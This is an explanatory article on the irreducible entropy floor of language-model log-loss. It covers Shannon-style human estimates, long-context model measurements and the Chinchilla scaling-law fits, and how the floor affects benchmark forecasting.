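# The entropy floor of language-model loss and what it means for benchmark forecasts

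## What is log-loss, and why can it not fall to zero?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train it on enormous amounts of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. They measure its performance by log-loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or simply loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, so lower is better. Loss falls in a very regular way as developers use more computation for training, and many forecasts about AI rely on that regularity.

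Log-loss cannot fall to zero because writers make choices that nobody could foresee from the words already on the page, so even a perfect model could not predict every word with certainty. The true average unpredictability of text given its context is called its entropy, and it is the floor on a model's average loss. It is uncertain how high that floor is, and what would happen to language models' abilities if their loss came close to it.

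### From probabilities to a loss

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token in the web text they used.

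*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a model's output with the opening "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues "all the fish", a model with a larger vocabulary might give "all" the same 0.44, "the" 0.80 and "fish" only 0.02, each given the words before it. The loss on each word is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

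| Word that came next | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| fish | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Average | | 1.65 | 2.38 |

Almost four fifths of the total comes from "fish". This is typical of log-loss: a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing, so a single surprise can outweigh many of them. A model that had to choose among about five equally likely words every time would also average 1.65 nats.

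Log-loss also measures how compactly a model's predictions allow a text to be stored. An arithmetic coder, a compression program that can use a model's probabilities, would need about 7.15 bits (the sum of the last column) to store these three words. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest for compact language models, defines its loss as the number of bits the model needs to encode a text. Zero loss would mean storing the text in zero bits, which is possible only if the model gives probability 1 to every token that comes next.

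### The part that no model can remove

Suppose the four toy probabilities were the true frequencies, so that 44% of writers who had written "So long and thanks for" continued with "all", 33% with "the", and so on. A model that had learned these frequencies exactly still could not predict the next word with certainty. Its average loss, with each word's loss weighted by its frequency, would be 0.361 + 0.366 + 0.285 + 0.202 = 1.214 nats. This is the entropy of the next word in this context.

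A model that is more confident in "all" does worse on average. If it gives "all" 0.70, "the" 0.20 and the other two words 0.05 each, its loss when the word is "all" drops from 0.82 to 0.36 nats. Higher losses on the other three words outweigh that gain, and its average loss is 1.377 nats, which is 0.163 above the entropy.

The same split holds for any model and any text. Write $X$ for the context, $Y$ for the next token, $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. For each token,

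$$-\log q(Y\mid X) = -\log p(Y\mid X) + \log\frac{p(Y\mid X)}{q(Y\mid X)},$$

since the two terms with $p$ cancel. Averaging both sides over contexts and over the tokens that really follow them gives the identity that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, take as their starting point:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

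The first term does not contain $q$ at all, so nothing about the model can change it. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative, and the proof is short. For any positive number $z$, $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Put $z = q/p$ and sum over the tokens that can occur:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y q(y) - 1 \le 0.$$

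The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ everywhere. So the entropy is a floor, and the loss above it is the reducible loss, which a better model can still remove. The term "reducible" comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which applied the same split to images, video and mathematics problems.

The floor applies to average loss on text the model has not seen. A model can get below it on a particular page by luck or by having memorised the page, which is why researchers measure loss on text held out of training. The floor also depends on the kind of text. The evaluation in *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 held-out documents, including web pages, books, academic papers and program code, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally unpredictable.

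The floor also depends on the context. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, traces it to information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. Supplying some of that information may lower the floor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that more context never raises entropy. A model that can take in a hundred pages therefore has a floor no higher than one that takes in a sentence of the same text. Greater scale cannot bring a model's loss below the floor for the context it gets.

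The value of the loss does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is reducible. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a classic example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, all of which is reducible. A model predicting the report of a fair coin toss has the same loss, but it cannot be reduced. Arora and Goyal conclude that no one can work out the reducible loss from the corpus alone, and that some human judgement is needed.

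A model's own uncertainty doesn't show how much of its loss is irreducible either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that tokens to which it gives a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time, and still miss most of the information in the context. For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would be calibrated but would predict very poorly.

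Because the divergence is never negative, any model's loss on a fair sample of text is an upper estimate of the entropy. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used a simple word-based model to put an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character on the entropy of English, but a lower bound is much harder to establish.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

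Per-token loss is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tokens are. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts a text into fewer, longer pieces, and each piece is harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing per-token scores only between models that share a tokenizer.

The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one). *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists a whole string of papers that adopt bits per byte for this reason. The conversion is easy because the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of the bytes inside it, taken in order. The total loss over a text therefore stays the same and only the divisor changes, as *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) shows in a short derivation. In the mixed units that researchers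 most often need,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. In the *Parameter Golf* contest, the baseline model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which average about 2.4 bytes each. That equals about 2.04 nats per token. A model that predicted the same text equally well with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, averaging about 3.7 bytes each, would have a loss of about 3.14 nats per token, which is about 50% higher. An estimate of the entropy floor in nats per token therefore holds only for one tokenizer.

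### Power laws, and how a floor bends them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models across many sizes and found that the loss followed a power law in compute:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.05,$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor. Here ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, wherever one starts. Improvement is steady and very expensive: halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

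Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log L = \alpha\log C_0 - \alpha\log C$, so a power law is a straight line on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. The line's slope is $-\alpha$, which means loss falls by $\alpha$ percent for each one percent of extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw the line hold over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of a bend at the upper end.

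A straight line of this kind goes on down towards zero, which the entropy of text forbids. Kaplan and colleagues said so themselves: the trends "must eventually level off". The simplest repair is to let the power law describe only the reducible loss and to add a constant $E$ for the floor:

$$L(C) = E + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

To see what the constant does, take a made-up model family with a floor of 1 nat and a reducible loss that starts at 2 nats and halves with every thousandfold increase in compute. The total loss goes 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125. The reducible part falls by half at every step, as a power law should. The total falls by 33%, then 25%, then 17%, then 10%. On log-log axes the curve starts out looking almost straight, gets shallower, and ends up nearly flat just above the floor. At any point its slope is

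$$\alpha \times \frac{L - E}{L},$$

the original slope times the share of the loss that is still reducible. While that share is large, a curve with a floor is hard to tell from a line without one, and this is a large part of why the floor is difficult to measure. For images and video, Henighan and colleagues could fit the constant, subtract it, and recover straight lines. For language in 2020 they could not get a meaningful estimate of it, even with data from the largest models then in existence.

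The line on a loss chart can bend even when the models are learning as much as before. Kaplan and colleagues imagined appending a string of random tokens to every text in the training set. No model can predict random tokens, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount and the line would bend, even though the models were no worse at English. In that case, they argued, the meaningful measure is how far the loss is above the noise floor, and even a small decrease in that distance might reflect a real gain in quality.

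### Why forecasters tie scores to loss

Most people want to know what a model can do rather than its loss in nats, and they usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, is a widely used benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law and mathematics. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets about 25%. The highest attainable score on a benchmark is usually a little under 100%, because some answer keys are wrong and some questions are ambiguous. Majumdar found that top scores on two of the more ambiguous question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, had levelled off well short of perfect.

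Benchmark scores are hard to forecast directly because they can stay at chance level for a long time and then rise quickly, whereas loss changes more smoothly. Forecasters therefore often work in two steps: they fit the score as a function of loss, then use a scaling law to predict the loss for a given amount of compute. Lukas Finnveden did this in the 2020 essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using published results for eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. All eight had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for efficient use of compute, so model size was a misleading guide to what compute could achieve. Loss reflected both size and data. Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 stood for guessing and 1 for the best attainable result, and plotted it against the logarithm of the loss. The method assumes that two models with equal loss do about equally well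 on the tasks, regardless of how they reached that loss.

The entropy floor also complicates forecasts that plot benchmark scores against total loss. Total loss cannot fall below the floor, so if the trend holds, models can never reach the scores it predicts for lower losses. Finnveden recognized this problem but suspected that scores would keep rising with compute anyway, as the reducible loss (the part above the floor) shrinks.

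Whether that is right matters more if the bend is near. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in 2020, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts, and attributes this to the composition of the loss itself. That leaves open whether the line will bend soon because the loss is nearing the entropy of text, and whether benchmark scores would stall if it did.

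## How unpredictable is natural language?

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), starting with letter counts. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.76 bits of uncertainty. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, also using the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and using the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. The published tables went no further, and each extra letter of context multiplies the number of sequences to count by 27.

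### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon made up for the missing tables by using a fluent speaker's sense of which words, idioms and phrases are likely. His subject saw the start of an unfamiliar passage and kept guessing the next character until the guess was right. In one run of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 on the first try. The main experiment used passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80% of the time.

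The guess counts carry the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the counts alone. Shannon could therefore bound the entropy of the text using only $q_i$, the share of characters that took $i$ guesses:

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

The bounds differ because different kinds of text can produce the same guess counts. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%. Every character might be an 80–20 choice, which gives 0.72 bits per character. Or 60% of the characters might be certain and the other 40% might be 50–50 choices, which gives 0.40 bits per character. The formulas give these two numbers as the upper and lower bounds.

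For 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. His small samples caused visible errors. The upper bound rose from 1.8 bits with seven letters known to 2.3 with eleven, although extra context cannot make text less predictable. Shannon also proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor. Someone who knew no English and guessed at random would produce a "lower bound" of nearly 4.76 bits, even on a text that a perfect predictor could predict completely. Shannon thought that slack elsewhere in the formula more than made up for human error.

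Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, tried to narrow the gap by having a simple computer model of letters play the game. Mahoney estimated that the entropy of English is below 1.0 or 1.1 bits, based on where the model's entropy fell between the two bounds calculated from its guesses.

### Bets, compressors and larger crowds

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that players in Shannon's game give their best guess, whereas a language model has to estimate probabilities. Cover and King had addressed this difference in 1978 by asking people to bet. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) describes the method, in which bettors spread all their capital over the possible next characters and the stake on the right one pays out at a fixed multiple. With 27 characters and a multiple of 27, a bettor who puts half the capital on the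 right letter ends up with 13.5 times as much. The loss on that letter is $\log_2 27 - \log_2 13.5 = 1$ bit, which is also $-\log_2 0.5$, so the growth of the capital measures log-loss directly. Cover and King used the same Jefferson biography and obtained 1.25 bits per character for their bettors as a committee.

Compression programs give upper bounds on entropy without human subjects. A common type predicts each character from what followed the same few preceding characters earlier in the text. In *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited* (2016), Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski worked with up to 7.8 gigabytes of text in six languages and extrapolated the results to infinite length. They found that entropy might be about 20% lower than previously reported, though still positive. These compression programs make little use of distant context, so they tend to overestimate entropy.

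Bigger experiments with people came later. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii ran Shannon's game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 172,954 observations (*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, 2019). Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh ran the game in Ukrainian with 184 volunteers, who saw the first 70 characters of a sentence from a news article and guessed what came next (*Entropy of Ukrainian*, 2026).

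| Source | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Guessing game, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | Betting, same book | 1.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | Word-based statistical model | at most 1.75 |
| Ren and colleagues | Guessing game, paid crowd | about 1.22 |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues | Guessing game, Ukrainian | about 1.20 |

The last two figures agree closely, but both depend on which players the researchers kept. Ren and colleagues discarded the worst half of their sessions, which lowered the estimate by about 0.2 bits. Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded the worst 65%. Their upper bound would have been 1.83 bits with everyone included, 1.38 without the worst half, and 0.33 with only the best tenth.

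Dropping weak players makes sense because the best predictor gives the tightest upper bound. But choosing players by their scores on the same sentences being measured also favors lucky ones, and if the selection is strict enough, the result is no longer an upper bound. The 1.20 estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval, from resampling the sessions, runs from 1.10 to 1.19 and does not contain the estimate itself, which Lavreniuk and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

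### Why human level is not the floor

These experiments do not determine the floor, because people are not close to the best possible predictors of text. Lavreniuk and colleagues also ran language models on their Ukrainian sentences, which came from articles published after the models' training data ended. The loss of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fell from 0.98 bits per character at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 27 billion. The gap between the models and the volunteers is large, though the comparison is inexact because the models saw ordinary text with punctuation while the volunteers saw only letters and spaces.

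Lavreniuk and colleagues suspect that the models have overfitted to news. That would be a reason not to apply the 0.72 to Ukrainian in general, but it remains a fair upper estimate for this kind of news writing because the models could not have memorised these articles. Lavreniuk and colleagues also worry that many models come close to 0.60 bits, the lower bound from the human guesses. But that bound assumes ideal guessers and comes from a looser formula than Shannon's, which would put the bound above the best model's loss. The bound therefore does not rule out lower losses.

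In English, much weaker models already predicted text better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token in random web pages. The participants were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

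Guessing accuracy doesn't measure log-loss, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people passages, each with two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each token was to be the real one. From the answers, they estimated the probability people would have given the real token out of the whole vocabulary. People's estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because it rests on only 120 passages. Participants also had to choose from 11 preset probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to follow, so poor calibration probably accounts for part of their loss.

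In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro claimed that people predict text much better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 per word against 20.5. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study that had never measured it. In that study, people rated how human various sentences looked. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings for sentences from weak language models and extended it far beyond them to estimate human perplexity. The two perplexities also came from different collections of text.

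Psychologists who study reading often estimate human expectations with a cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that the task cannot measure low probabilities reliably. If a word has one chance in a thousand, a group of fifty people will probably never produce it, yet such words contribute heavily to log-loss.

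Researchers therefore turned to language models as stand-ins for human readers. At first, models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting how long people spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes how this match got worse past a certain point, possibly because models have far larger memories than people do. Models can reach a lower loss than people, so the entropy floor is below human-level loss.

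### Entropy over ever longer context

The guessing games gave people at most a couple of hundred characters, whereas a novel or a legal file offers a reader far more to go on. Theorists deal with this by taking a limit. The entropy rate of a sequence of characters $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is

$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} H(X_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}),$$

the uncertainty that remains about the next character as the known past grows without end. If the statistics of the text do not change with position, the limit must exist, because extra context never raises the entropy and entropy cannot be negative. It may, however, be zero.

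Wolfgang Hilberg, a German electrical engineer, argued in 1990 that the entropy rate of natural language is zero. He redrew Shannon's curve on logarithmic axes and saw a line falling steadily, although the original seems to level off at around 100 letters. On his reading, the total entropy of a text of $k$ characters grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the uncertainty about each new character shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits at 100 letters would then become 0.13 bits at 10,000.

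A long text would still contain more information than a short one under Hilberg's conjecture, but each additional page would contribute less than the one before. Dębowski calls the zero limit dubious, since it makes long texts almost deterministic, and finds a relaxed version more reasonable:

$$H(k) \approx Bk^{\beta} + hk.$$

Hilberg proposed that the uncertainty about the next character falls towards zero as a power of the context length. In an alternative version of his hypothesis, it still falls as a power of the context length, but towards a positive rate $h$. If Hilberg were right, the loss could in principle fall towards zero as models took in more context, although any particular context length would still have its own floor.

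### What language models show at 10,000 characters

Models can predict text using thousands of characters of context, more than people can keep in mind when playing the guessing game. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how the loss depends on context length up to about 10,000 characters. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and one they trained themselves. On long web pages from the public C4 collection, the losses at 100 characters lay between Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly as the context grew, with no plateau even at the longest contexts. Wikipedia articles showed a similar decline. Poems had a much higher loss, which appeared to level off.

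The decline on web text is much slower than Hilberg's square-root scaling implies, though it fits the weaker idea that entropy keeps falling towards zero. Scheibner and colleagues also checked for long-range structure without a model, by counting pairs of characters in the text. They found that characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other.

A falling loss does not prove that the entropy falls equally fast, because a longer passage may also help the model work out what kind of text it has, bringing its predictions closer to the true probabilities. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cautions that Scheibner and colleagues tested models on corpora other than their training data, where we should not expect convergence to the true entropy.

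A plateau isn't proof either. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, the loss at short contexts settled early in training, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. A model trained on more poetry might find long-range patterns that OLMo 2 missed. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

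In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) argues that the same curves are compatible with a positive limit. The theory assumes that each document is generated by its own variation on a shared grammar. More context reveals more of the document's rules, which makes the next token easier to predict. New rules appear less and less often, so additional context helps less. The remaining uncertainty approaches a constant, which De Giuli had to fit because the theory does not predict it.

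The fitted constants range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for web text, and are 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. The fits follow the curves closely over most of their length, but they are weak evidence about the limit. De Giuli read the data off published charts by hand and also adjusted some of the fits by hand. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss was still falling at the longest contexts, where the fitted curve had begun to flatten.

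The fitted limits are also hard to reconcile. OLMo 2, Llama and Qwen have nearly identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, yet their limits are 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 bits. The lowest limit for web text, 0.71, comes from the model that predicted the text worst, which Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves. Since nearly identical curves give limits 0.12 bits apart, the data do not determine the limit more precisely than that, and they do not rule out a much slower decline towards zero.

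### Two theories of where the predictability comes from

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) try to derive the entropy of language from the way texts are organised. They model a story as a tree in which the whole text divides into at most $K$ coherent chunks and each chunk divides again, down to single tokens. If every way of dividing a chunk is equally likely, the entropy of the tree grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on $K$. For $K = 4$ the rate is about 2.5 nats per token, compared with a loss of 2.56 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 Reddit stories.

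Language models then divided real texts into chunks, and $K = 4$ did fit those stories best. The best-fitting $K$ was two or three for children's stories and six for modern poetry, matching the order of the measured losses.

The ordering is interesting, but the near match between 2.5 and 2.56 is less impressive than it looks. The tree's entropy measures uncertainty about where a text divides, not about which words it contains. It is also fixed per token. A tokenizer with longer tokens would raise the model's loss per token but leave the theoretical rate for $K = 4$ unchanged, so the two numbers would no longer agree. The theory also does not test Hilberg's conjecture, because a tree of this kind has a positive entropy rate by construction.

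*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws* connects the decline of entropy with context to the scaling laws themselves. Its starting point is that a model can learn to use a word $n$ tokens back only if its training data show a correlation at that distance. Such correlations weaken with distance, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, while the random noise in the counts shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$ when the training set has $P$ tokens. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance,

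$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the entropy of the next token falls towards its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$, and the model quickly learns to use everything within reach, then the loss is approximately the entropy at distance $n^*$:

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Both exponents can be measured without looking at how the loss falls as the training set grows. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $\beta$ is 0.88, which gives a predicted scaling exponent of 0.185. At that rate, about 3.4 times as much data should double the useful context and remove a fifth of the reducible loss. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch matched both predictions within the margin of error.

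On this account, more data lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use more distant context, and the curve flattens when context from even further back would add little. The tests covered useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, and it is an open question whether the same mechanism dominates in models trained on trillions of tokens. The theory also does not determine the height of the floor. The researchers measured $\gamma$ by fitting a plain power law to the early part of the decline, where a positive limit would have little visible effect. Both values of $\gamma$ are well below the 0.5 that Hilberg's square root would require.

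### Why there is no single entropy of language

Any estimate of the entropy of English depends on the texts it is measured on. Shannon noticed that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. Dębowski gives an example of how an average over texts can mislead. If half of all texts were sequences of fair coin tosses and the other half were all heads, the average would be half a bit per symbol, but every individual text would have a rate of either one bit or zero. Real texts vary in a similar but milder way. For example, "lemma" is common in mathematics textbooks and "love" in romances. The entropy floor for a model's training mixture is also an average, so adding more poetry or program code would change it.

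The choice of alphabet also affects the estimate. Shannon's subjects never had to predict a capital letter or a comma, while Scheibner and colleagues allowed 93 characters. Adding the space to a 26-letter alphabet lowers the entropy per character by almost a fifth, because spaces are easy to predict. Differences between languages can be small. Ukrainian has seven more letters than English, but the guessing games gave nearly the same result for both. However, computers usually store a Cyrillic letter in two bytes, so per byte the Ukrainian figure would be little more than half as large.

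The last condition is what the predictor already knows. Shannon required passages that his subject had not read. Some of the Ukrainian volunteers reported that they could look up the full sentences online, and for anyone who did, the remaining entropy was zero. Language models also differ in what they already know. A report on an election is harder to predict for a model whose training data end before the vote than for one whose data extend past the count, and adding parameters to the first model cannot make up for the missing result.

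## How is the floor read off scaling laws, and how well is it pinned down?

A scaling law offers another way to estimate the entropy floor. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a curve to their losses, and calculate the loss the curve approaches as model size and data grow without limit. This fitted floor is an extrapolation, so it can be too low or too high, whereas a measured loss on fresh text is always an upper estimate of the entropy.

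### Early fits, with and without a constant

Kaplan and colleagues fitted language loss with no constant at all. For models with $N$ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and plenty of data, and for large models with only $D$ tokens of data, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095},$$

in nats per token. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, where the first formula gives 2.3 nats. It reaches 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and then continues towards zero. They did guess that the entropy might be near 1.7 nats per token, but they got that number from a point where two of their trends contradict each other, not from a fitted constant.

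Henighan and colleagues added the constant for images, video and mathematics problems. They fitted it twice for each kind of data, once against model size and once against training compute. The two constants should agree if they estimate the same entropy.

| Data | Floor from model size (nats per token) | Floor from compute (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
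| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The image floors agree closely. For the smallest images, at 8×8, this is because the loss curve has almost flattened within the data, so estimating the floor takes little extrapolation. By the fitted formula, a model with a billion parameters has a reducible loss of only about 0.02 nats per token on these images, less than 1% of its total loss. The loss curves of language models in 2020 were still far from flattening.

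The entropy floor for the mathematics problems should be about zero, because only the answers counted towards the loss and each problem has a definite answer, but the fits gave 0.28 and 0.14 nats. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which may explain why the models would not approach a perfect score even in the limit. Henighan and colleagues also suspected that weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, had affected the compute fit. Whatever the cause, a fitted constant can include errors that a better predictor would not make.

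### The Chinchilla formula

The first widely used floor for language came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, and they tested their answer by training a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

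$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The formula comes from splitting a model's loss into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f_N$ the best predictor that a transformer with $N$ parameters could be, and $\bar f_{N,D}$ the model that training actually produces from one pass over $D$ tokens. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) Then

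$$L(\bar f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \big[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big] + \big[L(\bar f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\big].$$

This is true by definition, because the extra terms cancel. The first term is the entropy. The first bracket is the loss added by having a finite model, and the second is the loss added by training it on finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues replace the first bracket with $A/N^\alpha$ and the second with $B/D^\beta$. This assumes that each added loss follows an exact power law, and that limited data adds the same loss for small and large models.

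They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A computer then searched for the five numbers $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that brought the formula closest to the final losses. The search compared logarithms, so that a 1% error counted equally at high and low losses. It used a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to larger ones, so that a few bad runs could not dominate. Because such a search can get stuck, they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result:

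$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The result depends on how much weight the small runs get. Hoffmann and colleagues set the Huber penalty to treat errors above about 0.1% as large. When they raised that threshold, the formula fitted the small runs more closely but predicted the larger ones poorly. They also noticed that the best loss for each amount of compute did not follow a straight line on log-log axes. Lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points gave different predictions. A floor would produce some curvature of this kind, but so would other departures from a power law.

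### A refit with a higher floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published chart that showed each run as a coloured dot. Each dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five with unusually high losses, and repeated the fitting procedure on the rest.

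| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ (nats per token) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| Size coefficient $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| Size exponent $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| Data coefficient $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| Data exponent $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original numbers in the table have more digits than those in the published formula. Besiroglu and colleagues found them in comments the original team left in the source file of its paper. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

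A second problem was that the original program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. This made the result so small that the search stopped before finding the best values, as the original team later confirmed. The refit describes the recovered data much better. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas the original formula recommends about 70.

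The estimated floor rose by 0.12 nats, about four standard errors. The web text used by Kaplan and colleagues has 4.3 characters per token. At that ratio, the two estimates are 0.57 and 0.61 bits per character, close to the bottom of Shannon's range. This conversion is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different text.

The two formulas give very similar losses at the model sizes in the experiment. The table below compares them for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

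| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

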